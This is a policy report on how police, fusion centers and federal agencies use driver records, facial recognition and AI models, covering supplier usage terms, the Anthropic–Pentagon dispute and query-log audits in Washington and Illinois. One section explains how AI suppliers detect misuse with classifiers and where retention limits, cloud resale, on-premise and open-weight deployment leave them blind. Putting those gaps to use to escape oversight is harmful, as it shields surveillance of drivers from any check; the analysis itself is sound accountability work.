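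The Utah Legislature's *Governmental Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) limits when government bodies may compare faces with state photo databases. The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) reported that an agency must request a search in writing, name the crime and give facts showing a "fair probability" that the person is connected with it. According to AGORA's *Utah SB 34 (Governmental Use of Facial Recognition Technology)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the statute restricts searches to serious crimes, bans them for civil immigration violations and requires yearly statistics.

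The new law largely wrote existing practice into statute, but it also meant the department could no longer relax its rules without asking the legislature. Indiana's center, by contrast, could drop reasonable suspicion from its search rules by revising a policy.

### The case for the centers

Police departments often lack the software, training or access to run a face search, and a fusion center can provide all three. Sending searches through a few trained analysts also keeps thousands of officers from searching the database directly. Brian Redd of Utah's public safety department, who helped draft the federal template, told KSL that the center ran no unnecessary searches and acted only when it had a photo and a case number from an active criminal investigation. A colleague added in KSL's *How facial recognition solves crimes in Utah* that supervisors managed the system under the center's privacy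 policy.

The department's briefing lists successes. In a passport fraud case, a search for the US State Department found two Utah identity records in different names. In a sexual assault investigation, an analyst identified a man. The Driver License Division, using the same technology on its own applicants, found 1,055 cases of fraud from 2011 onwards. These are good reasons to have a face search, but the department chose the examples. Without reports on wrong leads, nobody can compare the benefits with the harm.

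### Weak oversight, a leak and a whistleblower

Outside reviews of fusion centers have been much less favourable. The Senate subcommittee examined 610 draft reports that DHS staff at the centers had filed over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. DHS reviewers cancelled 188 of them, some because they might have violated privacy protections. The cancellations show both poor work at the centers and a review process that caught some of it. DHS dismissed the subcommittee's findings as outdated and misleading.

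Ten years later the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, reached similar conclusions in *Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (2022). It found that centers had monitored protesters and other people exercising their right to free speech, and had circulated unreliable analysis. It partly blamed loose rules and a lack of independent oversight, and urged DHS and Congress to supervise the centers more closely. The report's evidence mostly concerns bulletins and files written by people, so it is of little use for judging how accurate an AI model's output would be. But a center that does not catch its analysts' errors is unlikely to be better at catching a model's.

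Much of what the public knows about the centers' daily work comes from a hack. In June 2020 a group called Distributed Denial of Secrets published about 269 gigabytes of files from more than 200 police organisations, including many fusion centers. The files, known as BlueLeaks, came from Netsential, a Texas company that hosted the organisations' websites, and included bulletins about protests. The leak opened the centers to scrutiny they had avoided, but it also exposed the names, phone numbers and bank details of people in the files.

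George Loder, a Maine state trooper, sued the state police in May 2020, alleging that they had punished him for objecting to illegal practices at the Maine Information and Analysis Center. He accused the center of keeping information on gun buyers, opponents of a power line and staff of a summer camp that brings together young people from countries in conflict. He also alleged that it used licence plate camera data from states with looser rules to get around Maine's limit on how long police could store such data. If true, this would be the kind of policy shopping that German and Stanley had described.

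In December 2022 a federal jury found that Loder's employer had retaliated against him and awarded him $300,000. The jury did not rule on whether the center's files were lawful. The people in those files gained nothing directly from the verdict and may not know they are in them.

In 2021 the Maine House voted to close the center, but the Senate refused. Lawmakers instead required it to report to them each year. Legislators can ask questions about the report, but a summary that the center writes about itself is unlikely to reveal an improper search, whereas Loder could describe particular files because he had worked with them.

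### AI tools and federal oversight since 2025

Recent evidence on AI in fusion centers is still mainly about face recognition. In northeast Ohio, most police face searches go through the regional fusion center, which uses software from Clearview AI, according to Government Technology's *NE Ohio Police Have Facial Recognition, Policy on Using It*. Clearview compares faces with billions of photos it has collected from the internet. The center's policy on using the software was among the first in the area.

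In January 2025 a judge in Cleveland threw out evidence from a murder investigation because of one of these searches. The center had given detectives a Clearview match, and they used it to get a warrant to search the suspect's home. They did not tell the judge who signed the warrant that the identification came from face recognition. Prosecutors appealed. The Clearview search did not involve driver records, but the problem would have been the same with a licence photo. Even if a center attaches a warning to every match, a detective can leave it out of the affidavit.

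Federal oversight has weakened during the same period. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties at DHS helped develop the audit guidance for fusion centers, and its staff worked on the face recognition template. In March 2025 DHS moved to eliminate nearly all the office's staff, describing it and two other watchdog offices as obstacles to immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, the department committed to keep performing the office's legally required duties.

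In July 2025 DHS also planned to cut its Office of Intelligence and Analysis from about 1,000 employees to 275. The office sends staff to fusion centers and runs their annual assessment, which has covered whether the centers carried out privacy audits and acted on the findings. Police organisations protested that they would lose valuable intelligence, and DHS paused the plan. Their complaint was not about oversight, which the office also provides.

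### Who answers for a center's search

If a fusion center matches a security photo to the wrong driver's licence and a detective in another city arrests that driver, the detective has to explain the arrest and the center's administrator has to explain the search. The DMV can say that it only supplied the licence photo. If the analyst who ran the search was on assignment from a federal agency, the administrator and that agency may each consider the other responsible.

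The driver could complain to the center's privacy officer. In Indiana, the administrator appoints that officer, and if someone is not entitled to see information, the center does not confirm that it holds it. If the information came from another agency, the center refers the driver there. A court can demand more, but the driver first has to know that a fusion center was involved. Angela Lipps's lawyers thought to ask North Dakota's center for documents before she sued Fargo.

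The best evidence would be the submitted photo, the candidate list and the analyst's notes, which the center and its supplier hold. The detective's file shows what the police did with the lead. The DMV may have none of these records. Even a complete log at the center would omit the arrest unless somebody reported it back, and Utah's investigators did not report back convictions.

The consequences depend on who made the mistake. The driver generally cannot get damages under Section 1983 from a center that is part of the state police, but might have a claim against an individual analyst. Indiana's administrator can discipline the center's own staff. For a detective from another department, the administrator can cut off access and ask that department to begin proceedings. The department then decides whether to punish its officer for an arrest it may still be defending in court.

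## The terms of AI model suppliers

When an analyst gives a driver's record to a language model, the record usually goes to the supplier that runs the model. The supplier has its own contract with the analyst's agency, and its rules on surveillance can be stricter than the law. For example, the DPPA lets police search licence photos by face, but Anthropic, one of the largest suppliers, bars customers from using its models for face recognition. But the DMV is usually not a party to the supplier's contract, and the supplier often cannot see whether the agency obeys it.

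The terms below cover general-purpose AI models. They do not cover specialised software such as Clearview AI's, which the company sells to police for face recognition.

### What the customer promises

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all make the customer responsible for the data it submits. In a May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business terms, customers warrant that they have all the rights and permissions needed to provide their inputs, answer for everything their end users do, and are solely responsible for checking that outputs are accurate. A July 2025 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government buyers contains much the same promises. Google and Microsoft also expect the customer to obtain any necessary consents and to answer for its users.

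Anthropic's terms for schools require a school to warrant that it has authority under education privacy law before it submits pupils' records. The general terms have no such clause for driver records, so they cover the DPPA only through the customer's broad promises to obey the law and to hold the necessary rights.

A police force that sends records to a model in breach of its agreement with a DMV may also break its contract with the model's supplier. Only the supplier can enforce that contract, and it has little reason to, since it has probably lost nothing.

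The contracts also leave the police with most of the cost of a wrong output. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to cover customers' legal claims over intellectual property, which would not help the police if a model confused two drivers with the same name. The suppliers generally limit their liability to a year's fees from the customer. A wrongly arrested driver, who has signed no contract, could still try to sue the supplier for negligence, but would have to show that the supplier owed drivers a duty of care.

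None of the four suppliers trains its models on business customers' data by default, but Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let a customer opt in to a programme under which Anthropic may train on what the customer submits. A DMV that has forbidden training on its data therefore depends on the agency that holds the account not opting in.

### Limits on surveillance and face recognition

Anthropic has the strictest published limits of the four. Its *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, bars customers from using Anthropic's models to make or suggest a decision to investigate, arrest or charge someone. Customers also may not use the models to track people without consent through their movements, biometrics or associations, even by analysing data collected earlier. The policy gives face recognition and monitoring in police investigations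 as examples.

An asylum office could use Claude, Anthropic's model, to recommend a decision on an applicant's immigration status if a qualified person reviewed the recommendation and the applicant learned that AI helped produce it. But an officer could not use Claude to decide whom to detain.

OpenAI relies more on approving customers case by case. Its *Usage policies* (2026) have required its approval for any law enforcement use since 20 November 2026. A copy from late 2025 required approval only for national security and intelligence uses. OpenAI says that approved police customers can use its models in investigations, but that its principles for such partnerships rule out automated decisions that a person meets the legal standard for arrest or detention. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid customers to use its image features to help identify a person.

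Microsoft's best-known limit applies to OpenAI's models, which it sells through its cloud service, Azure. In May 2024 Microsoft banned American police from using them for face recognition. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reported that police elsewhere faced a narrower ban, on live face recognition with mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings.

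| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud (2025) | Microsoft Azure OpenAI (2024–25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police use | With OpenAI's approval | No decisions about suspects and no monitoring in investigations | No general ban | No general ban |
| Surveillance and biometrics | No face databases without consent, no live identification in public | No face recognition, no tracking without consent | No tracking without consent, no biometrics without legally required consent | No face recognition by US police |
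| Usual storage of API requests | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, or longer to enforce its policy | Up to 30 days, if flagged | Up to 30 days |
| Response to a breach | Suspension | Warning, slower service, suspension or termination | Suspension, usually after a chance to correct the breach | Suspension |

The published rules may not apply to a particular agency. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners, and Anthropic can agree to different limits with government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. To find out which limits apply, a DMV would have to ask the agency for its contract.

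The agency may also be working under an older version of the supplier's policies. Under OpenAI's terms for US government buyers, an agency is bound by the policies in force at its latest order or renewal. An agency that signed in May 2026 would not yet need approval for ordinary police work unless it had since renewed or placed another order. Anthropic's government terms similarly delay most changes to its usage policy until the next order term, unless the customer buys more services before then.

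### Suspending a government customer

Under the standard agreement, OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates its policies. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* found that this provision was still in place in August 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, approved a government version on 30 April 2026 with the provision removed.

For federal customers, an addendum to OpenAI's terms sends any suspension for breaking its policies to the federal process for contract disputes, and OpenAI must keep providing the service until that process ends. OpenAI can still suspend them when the law requires it or in a "Security Emergency". That term is defined broadly and includes use that could infringe other people's rights, so OpenAI might invoke it over an illegal search of driver records. Anthropic's government terms also require it to continue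 service during a dispute, although it may suspend access temporarily if it sees a risk to its services.

A supplier that discovered a federal agency was using its model to track people could therefore have to keep supplying the model for months. By contrast, Washington's licensing department could close ICE's accounts as soon as it concluded that ICE had broken the rules.

### How suppliers look for misuse

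The first check is usually a *classifier*, a model that scores each request or response for signs of banned use. If the score is high enough, the system can block the response or flag it for a person to review. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use this way, and Google and Microsoft let authorised employees read flagged requests.

Suppliers also check who their customers are. Anthropic's government customers must answer reasonable requests for information to verify their identity and how they use the service. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was collecting facial geometry to verify the identity of individual users it had flagged.

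These methods work best when the text itself is suspicious, as with instructions for making a weapon. A driver's record looks the same whether the person asking wants to return a stolen car or find an ex-wife. A classifier might flag a thousand face photos or an instruction to rank immigrants for arrest, but it would be unlikely to flag a request to summarise one registration.

Some customers do much of the checking themselves. OpenAI offers a version of its service approved under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. Agencies that build their own applications on that version must moderate what their users do and notify OpenAI of "notable spikes" in severe abuse, which would not include a single officer's search for an ex-wife.

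### What the supplier cannot see

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default, unless it needs them longer to enforce its policy or comply with the law. PhyseaWiki's *How long do vendors keep your data* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Under several common arrangements, the supplier keeps less than that.

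*Zero data retention* is an agreement not to store requests and responses once the model has answered. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse. Anthropic says it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under such an agreement. An investigator could see from those results that something had triggered a warning, but might have no text to read.

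Zero data retention protects drivers' privacy because the supplier keeps no home addresses that a hacker could steal. But it can also leave the customer without evidence. A September 2026 version of Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a service that lets organisations retrieve transcripts of their employees' sessions. The service stores these transcripts for six years by default in some applications, but it does not capture sessions on employees' own machines when zero data retention applies.

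Cloud resale puts another company between the supplier and the user. When an agency uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic's policy still applies, but Anthropic normally has no access to what the agency submits. Similarly, Microsoft does not pass Azure customers' requests to OpenAI. Suppliers therefore depend on the cloud provider to notice when someone breaks their rules.

Anthropic has made an exception for some models, which it calls "Covered Models". Customers who use them agree that Anthropic may keep and review their requests, whatever they had previously agreed about retention. Anthropic says the stored data stays with the cloud provider when the customer uses Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud. Suppliers can therefore regain some of the visibility into customers' requests that they have given up, but doing so means keeping more personal data.

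An agency can also run a model on its own computers. Google sells a version of its cloud, including its Gemini models, that runs in a customer's own data centre without an internet connection. The contract can still forbid surveillance, but the supplier doesn't receive the agency's requests, so it can't check them.

The supplier of an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, may have no customer relationship with the people who use it. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025 under a licence that lets people run and modify them freely. If a police force downloaded one and used it to summarise driver records, OpenAI would not know and would have no account to suspend.

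### One request and its logs

Suppose an analyst at a sheriff's office wants to know about the owner of a van. The office has an AI *agent*, software that lets a model use other programs, and has connected it to the state's system for driver queries. This example is hypothetical, but each step uses an ordinary feature of such systems:

1. The analyst types the plate number and asks the agent to summarise the owner.
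2. The agent sends this request to the supplier's API, with a list of the programs it can use. The model replies with an instruction to run a registration query.
3. The office's software, not the supplier's, carries out the query. It goes to the DMV under the office's ORI, and the DMV's database automatically returns the owner's name and address.
4. The agent adds the record to the conversation and sends everything back to the supplier's API.
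5. The model writes a summary. The analyst forwards it to a detective, who goes to the driver's home.

The office is responsible for what its agent does. Anthropic's usage policy expressly makes users responsible for actions their agents take through other systems. It is less clear whether the supplier allows the request. OpenAI would now have to approve the office's police work in advance. Anthropic permits police to do legal research but not monitoring in their investigations, and a summary of a named driver could easily be part of that monitoring.

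Anthropic used to list exceptions for back-office and analytical police tools. Its *Usage Policy Update* explained that these exceptions had made it hard to tell which uses were permitted, and that the new wording did not change what was allowed. A short policy is easier to read, but an analyst must still decide whether a summary counts as monitoring.

Each body would have a different part of the evidence. The table assumes that the office saves its agent's transcripts and that the supplier has not agreed to zero data retention:

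| | DMV | Sheriff's office | Supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who asked | The office's ORI | The analyst's login | The office's account |
| The driver's record | Which record, and when | The text of the record | The text of the record, usually for up to 30 days |
| The purpose | Usually nothing | What the analyst typed, and perhaps a case number | What the analyst typed |
| Use of a model | Nothing | The transcript | Both API requests |
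| The outcome | Nothing | The detective's case file, often in another system | Nothing |

No single log connects the record, the purpose and the outcome. The DMV knows that the office looked up the van but not that an AI model was involved. The supplier can read the analyst's explanation but cannot check it against a case file. If the analyst typed "stolen vehicle" while looking for an ex-wife, the supplier's log would contain the false reason too.

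The sheriff's office comes closest to having all the evidence, since it could match the transcript with the query and the case file, but it would be investigating itself. Matching the records might also be difficult if they did not share a case number, and impossible if the detective worked for another force.

The DMV can look for unusual patterns in its own query log, but it has no contractual right to see the supplier's log. OpenAI's government terms expressly give no rights to third parties, and both OpenAI and Anthropic treat what customers submit as confidential. A court order could overcome these limits, but OpenAI (2025) requires official requests for user data to identify the account and the time period. The DMV would know the time of the query to the second, but not the account or which supplier to ask.

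It would also have to act quickly. In the Kirkland case, the arrest came two months after the plate search. If an AI model had summarised the driver's record, the supplier would normally have deleted its copy by then, well before reporters began asking questions.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A supplier can learn enough to enforce its terms without reading a customer's files, as Microsoft did in 2025. In August, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

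Microsoft based this decision on its own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages. These records supported parts of the newspaper's reporting, such as that the unit used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft did not open the customer's files, because it had promised customers privacy. Its records could therefore show how much storage the unit had used, but not whose calls were stored there or what happened to those people.

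An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged at the time that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Smith later credited The Guardian with providing information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

The suspension probably had a limited effect on the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved them out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article. Microsoft could stop providing services but could not delete the recordings, just as a DMV cannot delete a bulk copy it has already supplied.

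### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about what the limits should be. An official had earlier complained that the company's policy made a moral judgement about how law enforcement agencies do their work, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*.

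The department had signed a contract with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 it insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

The department argued that the law and its own policies already governed both. It said that elected governments decide how to defend a country, and that commanders should not need a company's permission during an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, because the government can already buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

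Amodei's second argument fits driver records well. One registration reveals little, but a model could link millions of them to plate camera sightings and social media accounts, and each step might be legal. The department's argument also has merit, since voters cannot remove a company's executives. A limit written into law would be more legitimate than one set by a company, but Congress has not enacted one.

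On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them six months to do so. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other designation. Other agencies could therefore use Claude while the cases continued, but the department could keep it out of defence contracts. Anthropic has kept its limits, and the usage policy it issued in November 2026 still prohibits surveillance.

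### OpenAI's replacement deal

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The Intercept (2026) objected that the company offered the public no proof.

Much of the published wording refers back to existing law. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the department may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of laws and directives. It also may not use the system for domestic law enforcement except where the law permits. If those laws allow the department to buy and analyse data about Americans, it is unclear how much the contract adds to them. A June statement to Amnesty International has a similar weakness. In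 it, OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance among the illegal activities it prohibits, but did not make clear whether it would also prohibit surveillance that was legal.

An OpenAI employee defended the deal in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), arguing that critics had focused too much on the contract's exact words and that how the two sides carried it out mattered more. The employee also stated that OpenAI and the department had an explicit understanding that ruled out domestic mass surveillance, including through commercially bought data. The contract provides for OpenAI engineers with security clearances to work with the government, which could reveal more than a classifier would.

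That may be a good safeguard, but outsiders cannot test it. The department declined to answer The Atlantic's questions about the contract, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told the magazine that the public had to choose whether to trust OpenAI. The company accepts that it is not the right body to oversee governments. Its partnership principles, which it applies to its existing work with the department, call for officials with proper authority to oversee high-risk uses, with audit logs or misuse classifiers where needed. In them, OpenAI also accepts that its view of sensitive settings may be limited.

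For a data holder, how quickly the department replaced its supplier matters as much as the wording of the supplier's terms. Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of uses the company considered dangerous, but the department had another supplier by the end of the day. A DMV cannot rely on one company's policy to restrict what an agency does with driver records if the agency can take them to a competitor.

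### The federal procurement clause

In March 2026, a week after the dispute peaked, the GSA proposed a contract clause that would weaken suppliers' limits more generally. Clause 552.239-7001 would give the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and would bar the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would also forbid suppliers to train models on government data without permission, which would protect driver records that a federal agency had submitted.

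The proposal would keep legal prohibitions in place but remove many of the limits that suppliers have added. Under a contract with the proposed clause, Anthropic could not rely on its usage policy to stop a federal agency from using Claude to analyse driver records for an investigation. Anthropic could decline the contract, or the agency could buy from another supplier.

The government justifies the clause by arguing that agencies need to know what they have bought, and that a supplier should not be able to change the rules in the middle of an operation. But GSA did not need to go this far to solve that problem. The terms it approved with OpenAI the following month prevented sudden policy changes and restricted suspension, while still requiring agencies to follow OpenAI's usage policies.

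For driver records, a limit to lawful purposes excludes very little, because the DPPA has a broad exception for government functions. If the clause overrode the supplier's policy, a DMV that objected to a federal agency's use of AI would have to rely on its own agreement with that agency. An agency that gets its records through Nlets may never have signed an agreement with the DMV.

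## Auditing by query log

The state keeps a query log of what a federal agency asked for and received, even when the agency has signed no agreement. Researchers in Washington State have used that log to link hundreds of immigration arrests to particular searches, but they started from arrests they already knew about. Starting from the log to find unreported misuse is much harder.

Nearly all the evidence on these audits concerns lookups that officers made without an AI model. Flock Safety is a partial exception because its roadside cameras use AI to read number plates, but even there the auditors were checking searches that people had typed.

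### One entry in Washington's log

On 16 November 2025, ICE officers in Gresham, Oregon, spotted a man who had just left a Latino grocery store. He lived in Washington State and was in Oregon for work. The officers looked up his number plate, which sent a query to Washington's licensing department. The UW Center for Human Rights (2026) later obtained the log entry from the State Patrol and published it with the message text blacked out. It consists of a question and an answer:

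| Field | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message record number | 40596032085903 | 40596032085906 |
| Time | 9:48:56 a.m. | 9:48:56 a.m. |
| Message key | RQ (registration query) | RQ |
| Event | Input message | Output message |
| ORI | CAICE08T0 | WADOL0000 |

The ORI on the query belongs to ICE, and the ORI on the response belongs to the Department of Licensing. The two messages have the same timestamp to the second, so nobody at the department could have considered the request before the computer answered it. ICE's ORI begins with CA, which presumably means California, although the officers were in Oregon and the car was from Washington. An auditor can therefore tell which office's code the officer used, but not where the officer was.

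The blacked-out lines contain personal and registration details. An auditor working for the state could read them and learn exactly what ICE received, but probably not why ICE wanted it. The legible lines include no case number and do not identify the officer.

According to ICE's own documents, the officers were checking vehicles near the location of someone they were targeting. Once they had the man's name, they ran it through ICE's databases, concluded that he had no right to be in the country, and pulled him over. He told the Center that agents hit him with a pistol, used a Taser on him and pepper-sprayed his eyes at close range. A researcher who visited him in detention saw the Taser marks. The state's log of the episode contains only an exchange that took about a second.

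The message key gives a small clue about the type of search. In its records requests, the UW Center for Human Rights asks for six keys, including one for immigration status queries and another for licence plate reader queries. But agents use the RQ key for any ordinary vehicle lookup, whatever the reason. The Center noted that agents could also collect plates from automated readers and run them without visiting the place. It found no sign of this in its first nine cases, but if agents did it, the pace of the queries might be an auditor's only clue.

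The State Patrol keeps its log for six years, two years longer than the usual time limit for a driver to sue under the DPPA. Nlets has its own archive. However, the State Patrol and the licensing department gave the Center very different figures for the same kind of traffic. An auditor would have to find out why before drawing any sample, because a sample drawn from the log can't include queries missing from it.

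### Working back from an arrest

The Center hears about arrests from families, lawyers and community organisations. It then uses the state's public records law to ask the State Patrol for every query about the driver's name or plate over a short period, and compares the results with ICE's records or a witness's account.

In the Gresham case, the search covered 1 to 18 November and looked for the plate and several spellings of the man's name, including versions with zeros in place of the letter O. The State Patrol's computer finished in one second. Finding queries about a known driver therefore takes almost no effort, but it takes far more work to learn that agents arrested somebody and to get the documents that explain the arrest.

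The timing often suggests that the query led to the arrest. On 22 August 2025, someone using a CBP ORI looked up a man's plate at 7:55 a.m., and agents arrested him in Edmonds at about 8:30. In most of the first nine cases, the query and the arrest happened on the same day, and the longest gap was five days. When ICE's report of an arrest mentions a plate search, it is unlikely that another federal agency looked up the plate shortly beforehand by coincidence.

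The strength of the evidence varied. ICE's records supported six of the nine cases, and the driver's account supported another. For the other two, the Center cited a query and the discovery of an abandoned work van hours later. Only seven of the nine are known to have been civil immigration arrests, so not all nine are proven violations of state law.

Comparing the two sets of records also exposed a problem with the ORI. ICE's report on a 20 September arrest attributes the plate search to its deportation officers in Seattle, but the state's log lists a CBP code. Eight of the nine queries came from CBP codes, even though ICE officers took part in most of the arrests. The Center's October report, quoted in Through the Static's *UWCHR examines DMV-to-DHS pipeline in four states and highlights four loopholes* (2026), suggests that ICE was either using CBP's codes or asking CBP to search. An auditor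 who checked only ICE's codes would have missed eight of the nine cases.

The log is more reliable for checking whether a block on a particular code works. After Washington cut off ICE's deportation branch in November 2025, the licensing department's data showed no queries from that branch in December, according to the UW Center for Human Rights' *Research Update* (2026). Queries from CBP continued.

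### Hundreds of arrests and millions of queries

The number of verified cases has grown quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Immigration arrests that the Center had linked to a query |
| --- | --- |
| 8 January | 9 |
| 27 January | 15 |
| 27 July | 64 |
| 3 August | 86 |
| 2 September | 213 |
| 13 October | 356 |

The August figure comes from a fact sheet by the UW Center for Human Rights (2026), and the figures for late July, September and October come from the center's *DOL data sharing continues* (2026). By October the researchers had linked the searches to 38 ORIs.

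Part of the increase comes from delays in confirming cases. FOX 13 Seattle reported that in July the Center had 58 confirmed cases and another 122 awaiting confirmation. Many of the arrests it added in August and September may therefore have happened earlier, so the table cannot show how fast searches were increasing.

Dividing the January report's nine cases by the total number of queries does not give a meaningful rate of misuse. Washington's licensing data received 2,671,776 federal queries in the first eleven months of 2025, about 8,000 a day, so the result would be about one case in every 300,000 queries.

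Many of the queries were lawful. CBP made the vast majority of the queries, and it uses Nlets to check the enhanced driving licences that let Washington residents return from Canada without a passport. Including those checks in the total makes misuse look rarer than it is among searches made far from the border. The Center also counts only arrests that it heard about and could match to a query. Its director, Angelina Godoy, called the 356 cases "likely only a small fraction" of the total (Sundberg, 2026, *How ICE Continues to Wield Washington's Own Data*).

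An improper search doesn't have to end in an arrest, either. Agents who run every plate outside a hardware shop might look up thirty citizens before finding one person to detain. The Center's count would not include those thirty, although the agents searched their records for the same forbidden purpose. The true rate could be far higher than one in 300,000, but nobody has the evidence to calculate it.

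### The state's reply

Washington's governor, State Patrol and licensing department responded to the January report in a ten-page joint statement. Shapiro reported in *Immigration agents still access WA licensing data, UW report shows* that they called parts of a draft "misleading" and "incendiary". They objected to the suggestion that state officials were actively taking part in immigration enforcement, saying that no one can tell the purpose of a query from the query itself. They also defended CBP's access, saying it might help officers stop, for example, a suspected human trafficker from flying out with a child.

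Washington state denied breaking its own law and said it had shut off ICE's access in November, according to Axios' *Driver data used for immigration arrests, UW reveals* (2026). By mid-July 2026 it had blocked more than 108,000 search attempts. The state also attaches a notice to its records stating that they are not for civil immigration enforcement. Agents arrested one driver despite the notice, and Godoy showed FOX 13 Seattle that driver's record, which had the notice and the owner's details on the same page.

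The officials are right about what a query contains, but if the state can't tell a lawful query from a forbidden one, it can't know whether it is obeying the Keep Washington Working Act, which restricts state agencies as well as federal agents. The Center's matches also showed the missing purpose of particular queries. State officials could do the same matching on a larger scale, because they have easier access to the log than the researchers, who have to request it one driver at a time. The Center has asked the state to give independent researchers the whole six-year log, with safeguards for drivers' privacy.

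The purpose of a query may be hidden even when the agency is known. The Seattle Times found that federal agents had queried Nlets six times about a high school theatre manager before arresting him. One of the queries appears to have come from the Drug Enforcement Administration. The Trump administration has assigned many federal agencies to immigration work, so an auditor who made the usual assumption that a drugs agency was looking for drugs could be wrong.

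### Twelve police agencies in Illinois

Illinois instead audited a sample of police agencies, and the records were sightings from number plate cameras, not driver records. Flock Safety sells the cameras to police departments, which can let other agencies search the sightings. *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026) reports that about 7,000 agencies have contracts with the company.

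A 2023 Illinois law forbids sharing license plate data to enforce immigration law or other states' abortion laws. In the spring of 2025, a Texas sheriff's office searched cameras across the country, including those in Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb, for a woman who had had an abortion. Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* reported that the suburb's police chief said he had not known his department had switched on that kind of sharing.

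Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias, whose office also runs driver licensing, ordered an audit. His office sampled 12 local agencies and announced in August that Flock had given CBP access to Illinois data. According to *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025), the office said Flock had no proper safeguards and was running a pilot programme with CBP that Flock's own leadership did not know about.

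Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, described limited pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations to combat human trafficking and fentanyl. He paused them and admitted that the company had not built separate permissions for federal users. But Adams (2025) reported in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* that Flock disputed Giannoulias's legal conclusions.

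The audit was better at finding access than at showing how CBP had used it. According to an Associated Press report quoted in Miller's *Giannoulias* (2025), Giannoulias did not say that CBP had been looking for immigrants. The state law contained no specific penalty, so the immediate consequences were commercial. Flock closed CBP's access, and the city of Evanston turned off its cameras and began to cancel its contract. When Giannoulias widened the audit, his office found that Forest Park's police had also shared plate data with CBP, through a Motorola system. His office ordered that access shut off, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

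Evidence of CBP's searches was already available elsewhere. Miller also quotes 404 Media's report that the Boulder, Colorado, police log contained at least 118 CBP searches from one month in 2025. Each search covered at least 82,000 cameras. The creator of a crowdsourced map of Flock cameras had obtained the log through a records request. Thousands of police departments may have held the same evidence, because Flock copies each search into the audit trail of every agency whose cameras were searched. An Nlets query about a Washington driver leaves copies in far fewer places.

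### Search reasons

Flock's logs include a field for officers to give a reason for the search, which Washington's logs lack. The ACLU of Oregon credits this field with exposing the Texas abortion search and many immigration searches, since officers had written down what they were doing. Reporters analysing logs from five Virginia counties found about 50 searches related to immigration in less than a year.

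Officers have less reason to be candid once they know somebody checks their stated reasons. In June 2025 Flock introduced a filter to block searches with forbidden reasons, such as abortion in Illinois. According to Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), officers soon realised they could enter "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead. Flock then replaced the text box with a menu of acceptable reasons. Aron Leifer had simply picked a reason from a similar menu on Arcanum's website when he bought Erik Gordon's address.

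The filter can also fail when the officer is honest. Flock says it automatically keeps immigration searches out of Illinois data. Miller (2026), in *Flock coverage roundup*, describes an alert the company sent to police in Richmond, Virginia, after an analyst from the federal firearms agency used their system. Two of the analyst's searches had reached Illinois data with "ICE" in the query field.

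In September 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published an analysis of the reasons officers had logged for their searches, which included jokes, gibberish and vague entries. One officer entered "LMAO", according to Tech Times UK's *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities. His Reason* (2026). The headline of Collins (2026), *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone'*, quotes another officer's entry.

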